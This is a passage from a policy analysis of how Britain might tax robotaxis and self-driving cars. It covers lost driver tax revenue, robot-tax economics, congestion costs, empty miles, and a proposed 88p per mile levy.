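Until January 2026, some large ride-hailing companies used a VAT scheme meant for tour operators. It let them pay VAT only on their margin, so they typically paid about 4 per cent of the fare instead of the standard 20 per cent. The government stopped this and said in *Black cabs backed with fairer tax system* (2026) that the change would protect around £700 million in revenue.

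In London a private hire operator must sell the ride to the passenger itself, so it now owes VAT on the full fare. Elsewhere, according to TaxiPoint, the operator may act as the driver's agent, and the driver then counts as the seller. A business must register for VAT only if its turnover exceeds £90,000 a year, and Tax Adviser, a magazine for tax professionals, notes that many minicab drivers earn less than that. Their passengers pay no VAT. Some operators outside London have changed their business model since the government announced the reform, and as a result the OBR cut its VAT forecast for 2026-27 by about £400 million, more than half of the £700 million. The October 2026 Budget included another measure to make private hire operators pay more VAT, so the advantage of acting as an agent may not last.

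A robotaxi company can't use this arrangement because it has no driver to name as the seller. The threshold isn't much help either, because a single car making 24 trips a day at £12 each would take in about £105,000 a year.

A full-time driver with 75 fares a week at £12 each takes about £45,000 over a 50-week year. If a robotaxi carried the same passengers at the same price, £7,500 of that would be VAT. The state already collects some VAT from the driver's work, because a driver who is not registered for VAT cannot reclaim the VAT on fuel, repairs and the app's commission. If that came to £3,000, the robotaxi would bring in an extra £4,500 of VAT, more than the £3,230 the driver paid in income tax and National Insurance.

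In London, where robotaxis are due to arrive first, this gain would be much smaller. Passengers already pay VAT on private hire fares, and if robotaxis charged less, the VAT on each ride would fall too. The exception is passengers who switch from black cabs, whose drivers sell rides directly. HMRC's *Private Hire Vehicle Operators and the change in legislation* confirms that the reform did not affect rides sold this way.

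### Other work and new jobs

A driver who finds another job still pays tax, and the state may collect more than before. An employee on £25,000 pays 8 per cent National Insurance, instead of the 6 per cent a self-employed driver pays, and the employer pays 15 per cent on everything above £5,000. Including income tax, the total is about £6,480, twice what the self-employed driver paid on the same income. If half of the displaced drivers took jobs at that wage and the other half never worked again, the Treasury would collect as much from the group as it did before.

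That assumption is generous for older drivers and for those who drive because they need flexible hours. A driver who takes a job somebody else would have filled also adds little to total tax revenue, at least until the other person finds work.

The same caution applies to the jobs that robotaxi companies create. A depot worker on £30,000 would bring in about £8,600 in tax, including the employer's share, but with one job for every five robotaxis, that is only about £1,700 per car. An engineer on £90,000 would bring in about £40,000, as much tax as twelve drivers. But many of these engineers would otherwise have had good jobs elsewhere in Britain, so the Treasury's net gain would be smaller.

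### Profits, and where companies book them

When robotaxis replace drivers, some of the money the drivers used to earn pays for sensors, software and depots, and some may reach passengers as lower fares. The rest becomes profit, on which large companies in Britain pay 25 per cent corporation tax.

Suppose one robotaxi in London does the work of two full-time drivers and charges the same fares, so VAT on the fares stays the same. The two drivers made £50,000 between them. Suppose also that £20,000 of this now covers the robotaxi's extra costs and £30,000 is profit. The table shows how tax revenue would change each year.

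| | Profit taxed in Britain | Profit booked abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Income tax and National Insurance from the two drivers | −£6,500 | −£6,500 |
| Corporation tax on £30,000 | +£7,500 | £0 |
| Tax on a fifth of a depot job | +£1,700 | +£1,700 |
| Total if neither driver finds other work | +£2,700 | −£4,800 |
| Total if one driver finds a job at £25,000 | +£9,200 | +£1,700 |

The division between costs and profit is invented, and early robotaxi services may make no profit at all. Companies can also deduct the cost of their vehicles and, within limits, set past losses against later profits, so a company with a growing fleet might pay no corporation tax for years. If strong competition forced companies to pass the whole £30,000 on to passengers as lower fares, there would be no profit to tax, and VAT on the fares would fall by £6,000. But passengers would spend the savings on other things,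 many of which also carry VAT.

Companies can legally move profit abroad. The British company that runs the cars can pay a fee to a related overseas company that owns the driving software. The fee counts as a cost in Britain, so a fee of £30,000 per car would eliminate the taxable profit in the example. Tax law requires related companies to charge each other what unrelated companies would have agreed. That price is hard to check when nobody else sells the same software, although HMRC could compare the fee with what Wayve charges carmakers or what Baidu charges Lyft. VAT is much harder to avoid in this way because it is due on rides in Britain wherever the software's owner is based.

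Waymo and Baidu own their software abroad, so the fees for using it would leave Britain. Wayve hopes to earn licence fees from foreign carmakers, which would bring money into Britain. This gives some support to Wayve's argument, as Andersen reports it, that the technology will generate tax revenue of its own. But a young company that has spent heavily on research usually has large losses to set against its first profits, so the Treasury could wait a while for that revenue.

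## Choosing what to tax: the vehicle, the mile, the fare or the profit

The Centre proposes taxing miles, but the government could instead tax each self-driving vehicle, each fare or the operators' profits, or it could charge everyone who uses the roads. Taxing miles would reduce congestion better than taxing vehicles, fares or profits, but it is a poor way to deal with lost jobs because many self-driving miles take no work from anyone. Economists who have worked out how heavily to tax automation recommend rates much lower than 88 pence a mile, and they mostly expect the tax to shrink or end.

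### What each charge would change

Suppose a robotaxi makes 24 five-mile trips a day at £12 each, drives another 60 miles empty, and earns its operator a profit of £30,000 a year. The government wants £20 a day from it, or £7,300 a year. The table shows the rate at which each tax would raise that amount and how the tax would affect the operator's decisions. The extra trip in the last column includes two and a half empty miles.

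| What the government taxes | Rate needed | Tax saved by cutting 30 empty miles | Tax on one extra trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vehicle | £7,300 a year | None | None |
| The mile | 11p | £3.33 | 83p |
| The fare | 83p, or 7% | None | 83p |
| The profit | 24% | None | 24% of the profit on the trip |

A charge per vehicle is the simplest to collect. But once the operator has paid it, extra miles are tax-free, so the operator would run fewer cars and keep each one busier, including in the rush hour. For a privately owned self-driving car that covers 7,000 miles a year, the same £7,300 would come to more than £1 a mile, which is far too high, so private cars would need their own rate.

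Of the four taxes, only the charge per mile lowers an operator's tax bill when it cuts empty miles. Its weakness is that a flat rate costs as much per mile on a deserted road at midnight as on a city street in the morning rush hour.

A charge on fares, which San Francisco already applies to driverless rides, tracks lost work more closely, because a taxi or private hire driver might otherwise have driven each trip. But it does not cover empty miles or privately owned cars.

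A tax on profits changes the operator's behaviour least, because the number of trips that earns the most before tax usually also earns the most after it. It is therefore a good way to raise money, but it would do little to reduce traffic. It would also raise little from young companies that make losses, or from those that book their profits abroad.

Charging all road use would cover human drivers too. *Driving Growth*, a report from the centre-right think tank Policy Exchange, proposes replacing fuel duty and vehicle excise duty with such a charge. A former transport secretary who endorsed the report recalls suggesting a motorway pilot at 1p a mile some 30 years earlier.

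### Gates's robot tax

According to *Should Robots Be Taxed?* (Rebelo, Teles and Guerreiro, 2017), Bill Gates proposed a robot tax in 2017 because the state would need to replace the tax revenue from routine jobs lost to machines.

Gates returned to the subject in August 2026 with an essay, *The choices we make about AI now are critical* (2026). Pringle (2026), in *Bill Gates wants to tax robots to deter businesses from replacing humans*, quotes its main argument. An American employer pays payroll tax on a worker's wages but can usually deduct the whole cost of a robot immediately, so the tax system "nudges you toward replacing people with machines". Gates would tax robots and AI tokens, the small chunks of text that AI companies count to bill for the use of their models. The tax would slow automation a little, pay for retraining and a stronger safety net, and exempt uses such as making medicine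 cheaper.

In December Gates wrote to the US Congress in milder terms. Marsano (2026) reports in *Bill Gates hands Congress 7-step AI plan* that Gates asked lawmakers to consider tax changes that favour employing people and to identify work that should be reserved for humans.

Gates's account of the tax system doesn't fit British private hire drivers very well. Most are self-employed, so a company that replaces them with robotaxis doesn't avoid any payroll tax, and the drivers can deduct the cost of their cars just as the company can.

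The 2017 proposal drew strong criticism. Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary, called it "protectionism against progress". Robert Seamans, a professor at New York University, argued that a robot tax would discourage investment and reduce growth. He said it would also reduce hiring and wage growth where robots help workers do their jobs. The Institute of Economic Affairs, a British free-market think tank, has also criticised robot taxes.

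Seamans's point about helping workers is weaker here, because a robotaxi does nearly all of a driver's job and creates few other jobs. The point about growth still applies. Gates accepts that the tax would cause some inefficiency but thinks a society made richer by AI could afford it. He also thinks critics overlook what work means to people beyond their pay.

Few governments have tried anything like the proposed tax. Dizikes (2022) notes in the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) article *Should we tax robots?* that South Korea reduced its incentives for companies to install robots, and that European Union policymakers considered a robot tax but did not enact one.

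### The case against taxing machines

The economic case against such taxes goes back to *Optimal Taxation* by Diamond and Mirrlees (1971). They asked how a government should raise money and help poorer people when every available tax distorts somebody's choices, and concluded that it should tax what people earn and buy, but not what businesses use in production. Economists call this the production efficiency theorem. A later paper, *Optimal Inefficient Production*, lists some of its implications, including free trade and equal taxation of different industries. VAT works similarly because most businesses can reclaim the VAT on what they buy, and the final customer bears the tax.

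Suppose people in a town take 100 taxi trips a day, 50 on simple roads and 50 on difficult ones. A trip with a human driver costs £12 to provide, of which £6 pays the driver. Robotaxis can do the trips on simple roads for £9 each and those on difficult roads for £11 each. Fares equal costs plus any tax, and the council wants to raise £100 a day.

The council could charge £2 for each robotaxi trip. A robotaxi trip on the simple roads would then cost £11, still less than a trip with a driver. On the awkward roads it would cost £13, so drivers would do those trips for £12. The council would get its £100, and passengers would pay £1,150 in total.

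Or it could charge £1 for every trip, whoever drives. Robotaxis would then do all 100, the council would still get £100, and passengers would pay £1,100. Passengers pay £50 more under the robotaxi tax because half of the trips cost more to provide than they need to. With the tax on all trips, the town could give that £50 to the drivers without leaving anyone else worse off than under the robotaxi tax.

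The theorem depends on strong assumptions. Rebelo and colleagues explain that the government needs enough separate taxes to influence every relative price, including the wage of each type of worker. It would have to be able to tax a taxi driver and an office worker at different rates even if they earned the same. No real income tax does this, and most recent arguments for taxing robots start from that limitation.

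However, the theorem is not an argument against a congestion charge. The price of a trip does not reflect the delay it causes other people, so a charge for that delay makes production more efficient.

### When a tax on automation makes sense

In the model of Rebelo and colleagues, robots replace workers in routine jobs and make workers in non-routine jobs more productive. Robots get cheaper every decade, but people choose their type of job before they start work and cannot change later. The government sees how much people earn but not which type of job they do.

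This makes it difficult to help routine workers through income tax alone. If the government treats low incomes very generously, some better-paid people will work fewer hours to qualify. A robot tax raises routine workers' pay relative to that of better-paid people, so the government can be more generous before those people cut their hours.

The best tax in their model is 5.1 per cent of the price of robots in the decade from 2018, 2.2 per cent in the next and 0.6 per cent in the third. After that it is zero, because the workers who could not change jobs have retired and younger people should have a reason to choose other work. The government has to announce this schedule and keep to it, which could be hard because Rebelo and colleagues show that every later government would be tempted to keep taxing robots to redistribute a bit more. They also reject Gates's original reason, because in their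 model automation raises output and total tax revenue, so there is no lost revenue to replace.

In *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, Costinot and Werning (2022) reach a similar conclusion with fewer assumptions about how robots are used. They allow for many types of worker, assume competitive markets, and again let income tax depend only on earnings. Their formula relies mainly on how much robots change wages at each level of income, which economists can measure. They use estimates from a study of American industrial robots between 1990 and 2007, which found that one more robot per 1,000 workers lowered wages by about 0.4 per cent.

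In their April 2022 draft, Costinot and Werning put the best tax at between 3.78 and 6.42 per cent. The range in the published paper was lower, between 1 and 3.7 per cent of a robot's value, according to Dizikes. The tax has no end date, but Costinot and Werning show that it may need to fall as robots spread, because each additional robot then does less to widen inequality. Werning says people who want a steep robot tax are "qualitatively right, but quantitatively off".

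The highest of these rates comes from Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020), in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*. They study employment rather than inequality, using a model with one representative household and therefore no rich or poor. In the model, companies assign each task to a person or a machine, whichever is cheaper after tax. Acemoglu and colleagues estimate that in the 2010s the United States taxed labour at 25.5 to 33.5 per cent but software and equipment at only about 10 per cent, falling to 5 per cent after a 2017 reform. Companies therefore automate some tasks that a person could do at a lower true cost.

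In the taxi example, a driver's time costs the company £6 a trip, but suppose the driver could produce only £4 of value by doing something else. The true cost of a human-driven trip is then £10 rather than £12. On the awkward roads, a robotaxi trip at £11 is cheaper for the company but wastes £1. The £2 robotaxi tax, which wasted £50 a day under the earlier assumption, now saves £50 a day. On the simple roads, robotaxis cost £9 a trip, so they are still the better choice, and the tax does not stop the company from using them.

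If nothing else in the tax system can change, Acemoglu and colleagues recommend an automation tax of 10.15 per cent, which would raise employment by 1.14 per cent. Companies would then automate only where it cut their costs by more than 10.15 per cent. Acemoglu and colleagues would prefer to tax labour at about 18 per cent and capital at about 27 per cent, which would raise employment by 4 per cent and leave no need for an automation tax. The automation tax should therefore last until the government makes those changes.

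Michel's *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas* questions whether the United States taxes capital too lightly, and warns that high taxes on AI would push its development offshore. A taxi ride across London has to happen in London, but the engineers who write the software could move abroad. The Tax Foundation's *Increasing the tax burden on automation hurts workers* objects that people replaced by machines, such as supermarket cashiers, can do other productive work. In the taxi example, the driver's time may therefore really be worth £6 elsewhere, which would make the tax wasteful again.

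None of these models is about robotaxis, but their rates can be roughly converted to an amount per mile. The last column of the table treats the whole £12 fare for a five-mile trip as the cost of the machine. This overstates that cost, because part of the fare pays for cleaning, electricity and staff.

| | Recommended tax | How long it lasts | Equivalent per passenger mile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebelo and colleagues | 5.1%, then 2.2%, then 0.6% | Three decades | 12p, then 5p, then 1p |
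| Costinot and Werning (published range) | 1–3.7% | May fall as robots spread | 2–9p |
| Acemoglu and colleagues | 10.15% | Until other taxes change | 24p |

The levy of 88 pence is more than three times the highest of these. Robotaxis could affect drivers' pay more than industrial robots affected factory wages, since they could take over most of an occupation, so a new estimate might come out higher. But other features of the British taxi trade weaken the case for any tax on automation. The driver on £25,000 in the previous section pays about 13 per cent of that in income tax and National Insurance, half of the lowest American figure for labour. (Drivers on Universal Credit face a much stronger disincentive, because they lose 55 pence of benefit for most extra pounds they take home.)

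The government can also identify the people it wants to help. In the first two models, it has to tax robots partly because it cannot tell who does which job. British taxi and private hire drivers hold licences and file tax returns, so the government could pay them directly without making robotaxis more expensive.

### Congestion and lost jobs need different charges

The Centre's levy combines a congestion charge, which corrects a harm that road users do to each other, with a tax on automation like Gates's, which charges for lost jobs. The two would often apply to different people.

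A robotaxi that carries a passenger through an empty suburb at midnight delays nobody, but it may take a fare from a private hire driver. Any tax on that trip should be for the lost job, not for congestion. A self-driving car that takes its owner to an office in central Manchester in the rush hour holds up other people but replaces no paid driver. A driverless lorry on a motorway at night may also take someone's work while causing little delay.

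The rates would differ too. Suppose the government wanted robotaxi operators to pay for a £10,000 grant to each of the two drivers whose work one robotaxi does. At 24 five-mile trips a day, the car would carry passengers about 219,000 miles in five years, so a charge of about 9 pence a mile would cover both grants in that time and could then end. A congestion charge should continue for as long as the roads are busy and rise if traffic gets worse, even when there are no drivers left to compensate. It might be well above 88 pence on some streets and close to zero in most villages.

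A single rate per mile can't work well for both reducing congestion and funding grants to drivers. If ministers set it high enough for central London, people in the countryside would pay heavily for congestion they don't cause. If they set it to pay for the grants, it would do little to reduce traffic in cities. Two separate charges would be more complicated, but it would be clear when each should change.

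### Why charge only self-driving cars?

An ordinary car takes up as much road as a self-driving one in the same queue and delays the people behind it about as much. If the levy is a congestion charge, it seems unfair to charge only the self-driving one.

The most practical reply is that new users are easier to charge than existing ones. At 88 pence a mile, someone who drives 7,000 miles a year would owe £6,160, compared with about £420 in fuel duty for a typical petrol car today. No government could expect to survive charging existing drivers that much. Few people own a self-driving car yet, so hardly anyone would face a new bill for something they already do. Policy Exchange's *A New Deal for Drivers* (2022) concludes from the defeat of earlier road-pricing schemes that motorists will accept a new one only if it raises no extra money overall and pays for projects they support.

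The Centre for Policy Studies, another centre-right think tank, earlier proposed replacing fuel duty and vehicle excise duty with per-mile charges that would also start with one group of vehicles. According to the IET's *Drivers should be taxed per mile starting with EVs think tank says*, the charges would apply only to electric cars at first, and people in rural areas would get higher mileage allowances.

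The government's eVED also applies to one type of car. Ministers say it will "support a fair and sustainable motoring tax system", as Jervis reports in *Pay-per-mile tax is coming for EVs*. But eVED narrows the gap between what petrol and electric car drivers pay, whereas the levy would create a new one. The industry still warned that eVED could slow the switch to electric cars, according to BusinessGreen.

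Another reply is that self-driving removes a natural limit on traffic. People who drive themselves lose time in a jam, which discourages some of them from setting out. Someone who can work or sleep in the car minds less, and an empty car loses nobody's time. This is a good reason to expect more traffic and to act before it arrives, but it doesn't show that a self-driving mile does more harm than a human-driven mile on the same street at the same time. O'Malley rejects the assumption that robotaxis will only increase congestion.

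Crash rates strengthen the fairness objection. According to Waymo's own data, which O'Malley cites, its cars had 95 per cent fewer crashes causing serious injury than human drivers over 271 million miles in American cities. London's streets are different, but if half of that reduction carried over, a charge for all the harm a car does to others would include more for crashes when a human was driving.

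Charging only self-driving cars can also undermine a congestion charge, because some passengers will switch to other cars. Suppose each extra car mile costs other road users 88 pence, whoever drives, and the charge prevents ten robotaxi miles. If the passengers drive six of those miles in their own cars instead, traffic falls by only four miles. That saves other road users £3.52, or about 35 pence for each robotaxi mile prevented. With a charge above 35 pence, some of the deterred passengers would lose more than other road users gained. (This ignores the small taxes that the other cars pay.) If only a quarter of the miles moved to other cars, the right charge would be 66 pence. The full 88 pence would be right only if no miles moved to other cars, or if human-driven cars paid the same charge.

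So there is a reasonable case for charging self-driving cars first, but at less than the full cost of congestion while other cars are exempt. Ministers could make this difference easier to defend by promising to extend the charge to all cars on the busiest roads, and to cut eVED and fuel duty when they do. Without such a plan, the levy would favour people who already drive over people who can't. A blind passenger in a robotaxi would pay a £4.40 levy on a five-mile trip, while a neighbour driving an electric car would pay 15 pence in eVED for the same trip.

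### Using general taxes instead

Andersen asks why cars should be singled out when AI is also taking over work in customer service, administration and programming. A special tax for each would be hard to design because officials would have to decide whether a company had replaced a person or had bought better software and never hired one. Andersen mentions changing taxes on profits or capital as an alternative to taxing the AI system itself.

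Taxes on profits and consumption avoid that problem. If robotaxis make Britain richer, the gains will reach somebody as profit, higher pay or cheaper travel, and most people will spend at least some of what they gain. The state can tax those profits and that spending without working out which machines replaced which workers. VAT and corporation tax already exist, and they treat a robotaxi company the same way as one that uses AI to answer the phone.

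The sums needed for drivers are small enough to come from general taxation. In the middle case for England described earlier, the state would lose about £140 million a year in taxes on drivers' work, or about £5 per household. Even giving every licensed driver in London £10,000 would have a one-off cost of £1.2 billion, or about £42 per household.

The main objection to a rise in VAT is that people who never use a robotaxi would pay while its passengers and operators benefited. It would also take a larger share of income from poorer households, which spend more of what they earn. Drivers might reasonably doubt that a future Chancellor would set aside money for them from general revenue, though the dispute over the tourist tax suggests that a dedicated levy wouldn't guarantee it either.

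General taxes also do nothing about traffic, because a company pays the same VAT on a £12 fare whether its car crosses the city at rush hour or at midnight. Congestion is therefore the strongest reason for a separate charge on self-driving miles, and the right rate depends on how much delay those miles cause.

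## Setting the rate and checking the revenue estimate

A charge of 88 pence a mile is about right for a crowded city street and far too high for most other roads. It would also cost passengers more than 88 pence for each mile they ride, because robotaxis drive some of their miles empty (more than two fifths for Waymo's in California). To raise £47 billion a year, self-driving vehicles would have to drive about a sixth as many miles as all British traffic does today. If passengers travelled less because of the higher price, revenue could easily fall to £30 billion.

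### How to calculate the cost of congestion

Suppose 1,000 cars an hour travel along a street at 20 miles an hour, so each mile takes three minutes. If ten more cars an hour, or 1 per cent more traffic, make the journey 1 per cent slower, each of the original cars loses 1.8 seconds a mile. Together they lose 1,800 seconds a mile, or three minutes for each extra car.

If an hour of a person's time is worth £12, the value used earlier, and cars carry 1.5 people on average, a minute of a car's time is worth 30 pence. Each extra mile on this street therefore costs other road users 90 pence, almost exactly the Centre's rate.

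In general, the marginal congestion cost is v × t × e, where v is the value of a minute of a car's time, t is the minutes it takes to drive a mile, and e is the percentage by which t rises when traffic grows by 1 per cent. In the example, that is 30p × 3 × 1. Most of the difference between roads comes from e, which is close to zero on an empty road and can be well above 1 in a jam.

Traffic engineers often estimate the effect of extra traffic with a formula that the US Bureau of Public Roads published in the 1960s:

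t = t₀ × (1 + 0.15 × (q/c)⁴)

Here t₀ is the time per mile on an empty road, q is the number of vehicles per hour, and c is the road's capacity, meaning the flow at which a journey takes 15 per cent longer than on an empty road, rather than a physical limit. Delay per car rises with the fourth power of traffic, so twice as much traffic causes 16 times as much delay per car. For the same reason, an extra car causes four times as much delay to everyone else as its own passengers suffer. The marginal congestion cost is therefore 0.6 × v × t₀ × (q/c)⁴.

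The table applies this to a street where cars travel at 30 miles an hour when it is empty.

| Traffic as a share of capacity | Speed (mph) | Cost to others of one extra mile |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 30 | less than 1p |
| 50% | 30 | 2p |
| 75% | 29 | 11p |
| 100% | 26 | 36p |
| 125% | 22 | 88p |
| 150% | 17 | £1.82 |

The Department for Transport publishes official values in TAG, its guidance on appraising transport schemes. They come from a national traffic model and vary by type of area, type of road and level of congestion, which is divided into five bands. The lowest band is for roads at less than a quarter of capacity, and the highest is for roads above capacity. The time of day matters only because it affects how busy a road is, so the same street can be in the top band at 8.30am and the bottom one at midnight.

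### What kind of number 88 pence is

In the table, 88 pence is the cost on a street carrying 25% more traffic than its capacity. Andersen does not say whether the Centre's rate is a national average, an urban value or a value for 2050.

An average of 88 pence a mile would be very high for the whole country. Suppose that all miles were driven either on streets as crowded as those in the last row of the table or on quiet roads where an extra mile costs 7 pence. For the average to reach 88 pence, 46 per cent of miles would have to be on the crowded streets. That share is hard to believe for a country where so much driving is on motorways and rural roads, though it is more plausible for robotaxis that spend most of the day in inner London.

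The 88 pence rate may also be a value for 2050, the year of the revenue estimate. The Department for Transport assumes that people's time becomes more valuable as their incomes rise. If incomes grow by 1.2 per cent a year, an hour will be worth a third more in 2050 than it is now. A rate of 88 pence in 2050 would then correspond to 66 pence today on an equally crowded street, and to less than that if traffic grows by 2050. If the Centre calculated its rate this way, the levy should start below 88 pence and rise.

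A congestion charge should match the cost of congestion after people have responded to it. If the levy reduced traffic on the 88p street by a tenth, the cost of one more mile there would fall to 58p, so the right rate would be between 58p and 88p. The right rate would be lower still if many of the deterred passengers drove their own cars instead.

The other aims of the levy don't justify such a high rate either. A levy of about 13 pence a mile would replace the taxes that the full-time driver in the earlier example pays.

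### Empty miles

The best data on robotaxis' empty miles come from California, where operators report their mileage to the state's Public Utilities Commission. *Millions of Trips, “Waymo” Empty Miles* (Abdelhalim, 2026) analyses Waymo's figures from August 2023, when its full commercial service began, to December 2025. They cover 13.8 million trips and 86.3 million miles. Waymo divides its mileage into three parts: repositioning or waiting for a request, driving to a pick-up, and carrying passengers.

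Passengers were on board for 53.6 per cent of the miles. The share was 36 per cent in the first month, rose to between 55 and 57 per cent by mid-2025 and then levelled off, leaving 43 to 45 per cent of the miles empty.

Average empty miles per trip fell from 5.1 to 2.8 over the period. Waymo's cars drove shorter distances to reach their passengers, probably because the fleet had grown and a car was more often nearby. But the miles they drove while repositioning or waiting showed no clear trend.

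Human drivers for companies such as Uber and Lyft don't do much better. Abdelhalim cites an earlier estimate that they have no passenger for more than 40 per cent of their miles. A robotaxi that replaces one of them therefore makes little difference to traffic if people take the same trips.

Some people had expected robotaxis to drive empty much less, since one company controls the whole fleet and can plan every car's route. In *Why, Robot* (Smith, 2026), the transport writer David Zipper says industry insiders had assured him that empty driving would fall to very low levels. Abdelhalim's explanation is that robotaxis start from a depot and have to spread out across the city, whereas human drivers start from their homes and are already spread out. A larger fleet shortens the drive to each pick-up but also means more cars driving around empty.

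The cars also have to charge. *Stay, Reposition, or Recharge* (2026), a paper on managing robotaxi fleets, estimates that a Waymo Jaguar's battery can run down after about six hours of continuous driving. It also notes that Waymo has mostly used a single depot in the south-east of its San Francisco service area. Several small depots would reduce the miles cars drive empty to charge, but land in inner London is expensive.

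Abdelhalim found an average of about 1.4 passengers per trip and no sign that ride-sharing was becoming more common. If the number of passengers doesn't vary with the length of the trip, a Waymo carries an average of only about 0.75 people per mile driven, half the 1.5 assumed above for an ordinary car. When someone takes a robotaxi instead of their own car, the same journey therefore adds nearly 80 per cent more miles to the traffic.

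### Extra travel

People may also travel more. *Self-driving vehicles could widen access while adding traffic* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports on a review that combined 195 estimates from 26 articles about American cities and metropolitan areas. The average estimate was a 5.95 per cent increase in total vehicle miles. These are estimates of what could happen with wider adoption, so they depend on guesses about prices and how much people dislike driving.

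Delays grow faster than traffic. Under the formula above, 5.95 per cent more traffic on a road increases the delay to each car by 26 per cent.

San Francisco has already had some experience of this with ride-hailing. Researchers at the University of Kentucky and the city's county transport authority found that weekday delays rose by 62 per cent between 2010 and 2016. Using a traffic model, they estimated that delays would have risen by 22 per cent without Uber and Lyft. The comparison depends on the model's accuracy, but it accounts for the growth in jobs and population over those years.

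In the most direct test of how people would use their own self-driving cars, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, gave households in the San Francisco Bay Area 60 hours of free chauffeur service in a single week. The chauffeur could drive them or run errands without them, much as a self-driving car might. The researchers tracked 13 people during that week, the week before and the week after. With a chauffeur, their vehicle miles rose by 83 per cent. They took more long trips and more evening trips, and sent the car out without them for a substantial share of the miles.

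Thirteen people are too few for a reliable estimate, and people given a free chauffeur for only a week have a reason to fit in as many trips as possible. But the experiment recorded real behaviour, and it supports the Centre's concern about traffic. It also suggests that privately owned self-driving cars could add more traffic than robotaxis, whose passengers pay for every trip.

### The London Assembly's concerns and O'Malley's reply

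London's official goals are to cut traffic by 10 to 15 per cent and to have people make 80 per cent of trips on foot, by bicycle or by public transport. The London Assembly's *Autonomous passenger vehicles London* set out the terms of the Transport Committee's investigation, which included the effect of robotaxis on both goals.

In its October report, the London Assembly Transport Committee found "considerable uncertainty" about many of the claimed benefits of robotaxis and about how well robotaxis would fit those goals. It had heard about cars hesitating or making unexpected manoeuvres. Russell, the chair, warned that driverless cars could delay buses or block a busy junction.

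Hesitation by robotaxis could matter a good deal on bus routes. If a robotaxi stops for 20 seconds in front of a bus with 40 passengers, the passengers lose a total of about 13 minutes, worth £2.67. The levy would do nothing to prevent this, because the charge per mile is the same whether a car hesitates or drives smoothly. A fine for blocking traffic would work better.

Not all the evidence to the committee was negative. Thomas Ableman, a former director of strategy at Transport for London, said that robotaxis could contribute to the mayor's transport goals with the right regulation, according to CILT's *Former TfL director warns that driverless taxis could increase delays and congestion*. (CILT is the Chartered Institute of Logistics and Transport.)

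Besides the cap on robotaxi numbers, the committee wants Transport for London to be able to issue and withdraw permits, as EconoTimes' *Khan Seeks More Robotaxi Powers; London Assembly Urges TfL Fleet Cap* (2026) reports. A cap would give London more certainty about the number of robotaxis than a charge would. But it would not limit how far each one drives, and an operator with a fixed number of cars would want to keep them on the road as much as possible.

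Many people own a car because they can't rely on public transport for every journey, including a 4am trip they may never make. O'Malley rejects the idea that robotaxis will only increase congestion, and argues that cheap robotaxis and more frequent driverless buses would let people live without a car. The Economics Observatory also lists less congestion among the possible benefits of self-driving vehicles.

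Because robotaxis drive some miles empty, they reduce traffic only if people ride in them for fewer miles than they used to drive. As a rough example, suppose that a household gives up a car that it drove 7,000 miles a year, and that robotaxis drive 40 per cent of their miles empty. The break-even point is 4,200 miles of robotaxi rides a year, or 60 per cent of the miles the household used to drive. If the household rides 3,000 miles, the robotaxis drive 5,000 miles in total, and traffic falls by 2,000 miles. If it rides 5,000 miles, they drive 8,333 miles, and traffic rises.

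Many households could well stay below that. Car owners have already paid for the car and its insurance, so one more trip costs them little, whereas a robotaxi fare covers the full cost of each trip. People without a car would therefore have a reason to walk to the shops or take the bus.

But people who never owned a car would add to traffic if they took robotaxis instead of buses, as would people who kept their car and used robotaxis as well. *Autonomous cars do not have to turn Britain into…* (O'Malley, 2026) is subtitled "How to solve congestion in our robotaxi future", so O'Malley seems to accept that congestion needs attention. Traffic could fall in outer London, where many people own cars, but rise in the centre, where most already travel by public transport.

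### What the levy would add to one trip

The £4.40 levy on a five-mile trip covers only the miles with a passenger. If 40 per cent of a robotaxi's miles are empty, it drives 8.33 miles for every five with a passenger. The levy for the trip is then £7.33, or £1.47 for each mile the passenger travels. If the operator passed on the full levy, a £12 fare would rise by 61 per cent.

The earlier estimate that a robotaxi would owe £38,500 a year left out the empty miles. With them, the same 24 trips a day would bring in about £64,000.

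The levy per passenger mile would be highest on short trips, because the empty miles depend more on where the car is than on how far the passenger is going. At Waymo's latest average of 2.8 empty miles per trip, a one-mile ride would involve 3.8 miles of driving and a levy of £3.34. A ten-mile ride would involve 12.8 miles and a levy of £11.26, or £1.13 per passenger mile. The higher price of short trips would encourage people to walk, but it would be hard on those who can't walk far.

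An operator that cut the empty share from 40 to 30 per cent would save £1.05 per five-mile trip, or about £9,200 per car a year.

The levy would also change what robotaxis do between trips. If electricity costs 6 pence a mile, a robotaxi can cruise at ten miles an hour for 60 pence an hour, far less than the price of parking in central London. The levy would add £8.80 an hour, so parking would be cheaper than cruising in many places.

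### A flat rate or one that varies

Centre for London, a think tank, has complained that driving along the Euston Road at rush hour costs no more than driving on an empty motorway at night. A flat levy would also charge the same for both.

Suppose each mile a robotaxi drives costs other people £2.05 on crowded streets and 10 pence on quiet roads. If robotaxis drive 40 per cent of their miles on crowded streets and the rest on quiet roads, the average cost is 88 pence a mile. The table compares a flat rate with one that varies, for a trip of five paid miles and 3.33 empty ones.

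| | Flat rate of 88p | Varying rate |
|---|---|---|
| Trip on crowded streets | £7.33 | £17.08 |
| Trip on quiet roads | £7.33 | 83p |

Under the flat rate, someone willing to pay up to £5 more than the normal fare for a late-night ride home would not travel, even though the trip would cost other people only 83 pence in delays. Someone else would cross the city at rush hour for £7.33 while costing other people more than twice as much. The varying rate would also encourage operators to keep empty cars off crowded streets, whereas the flat rate charges the same for an empty mile everywhere.

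A £17 levy on one trip would be unpopular, though it is less than the £18 a day that London already charges most vehicles in its central congestion zone. The daily charge would barely affect robotaxis, because it comes to 75 pence a trip for a car that makes 24 trips a day.

Economists have long preferred charges that vary. The IFS's *A road map for motoring taxation* (2019) notes that several cities already use them and that the technology exists. The Resolution Foundation's *Where the rubber hits the road* proposes a national charge of 6 pence a mile for electric cars and separate congestion charges, which local authorities, especially in cities and large towns, could add through the same GPS system. A similar design for self-driving vehicles would have a low national rate and higher rates on streets that are often congested.

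Varying rates also change how much different drivers pay. GB News' *Rachel Reeves urged to use ANPR cameras to roll out pay-per-mile taxes* gives examples from one road-pricing plan for ordinary vehicles. A rural tradesperson's annual bill would fall from £984 to £850. The bill for someone who commutes by car from Zone 4 in outer London five days a week would rise to £1,570. An electric car driver who goes into a congested town three times a week would pay £812 instead of £190.

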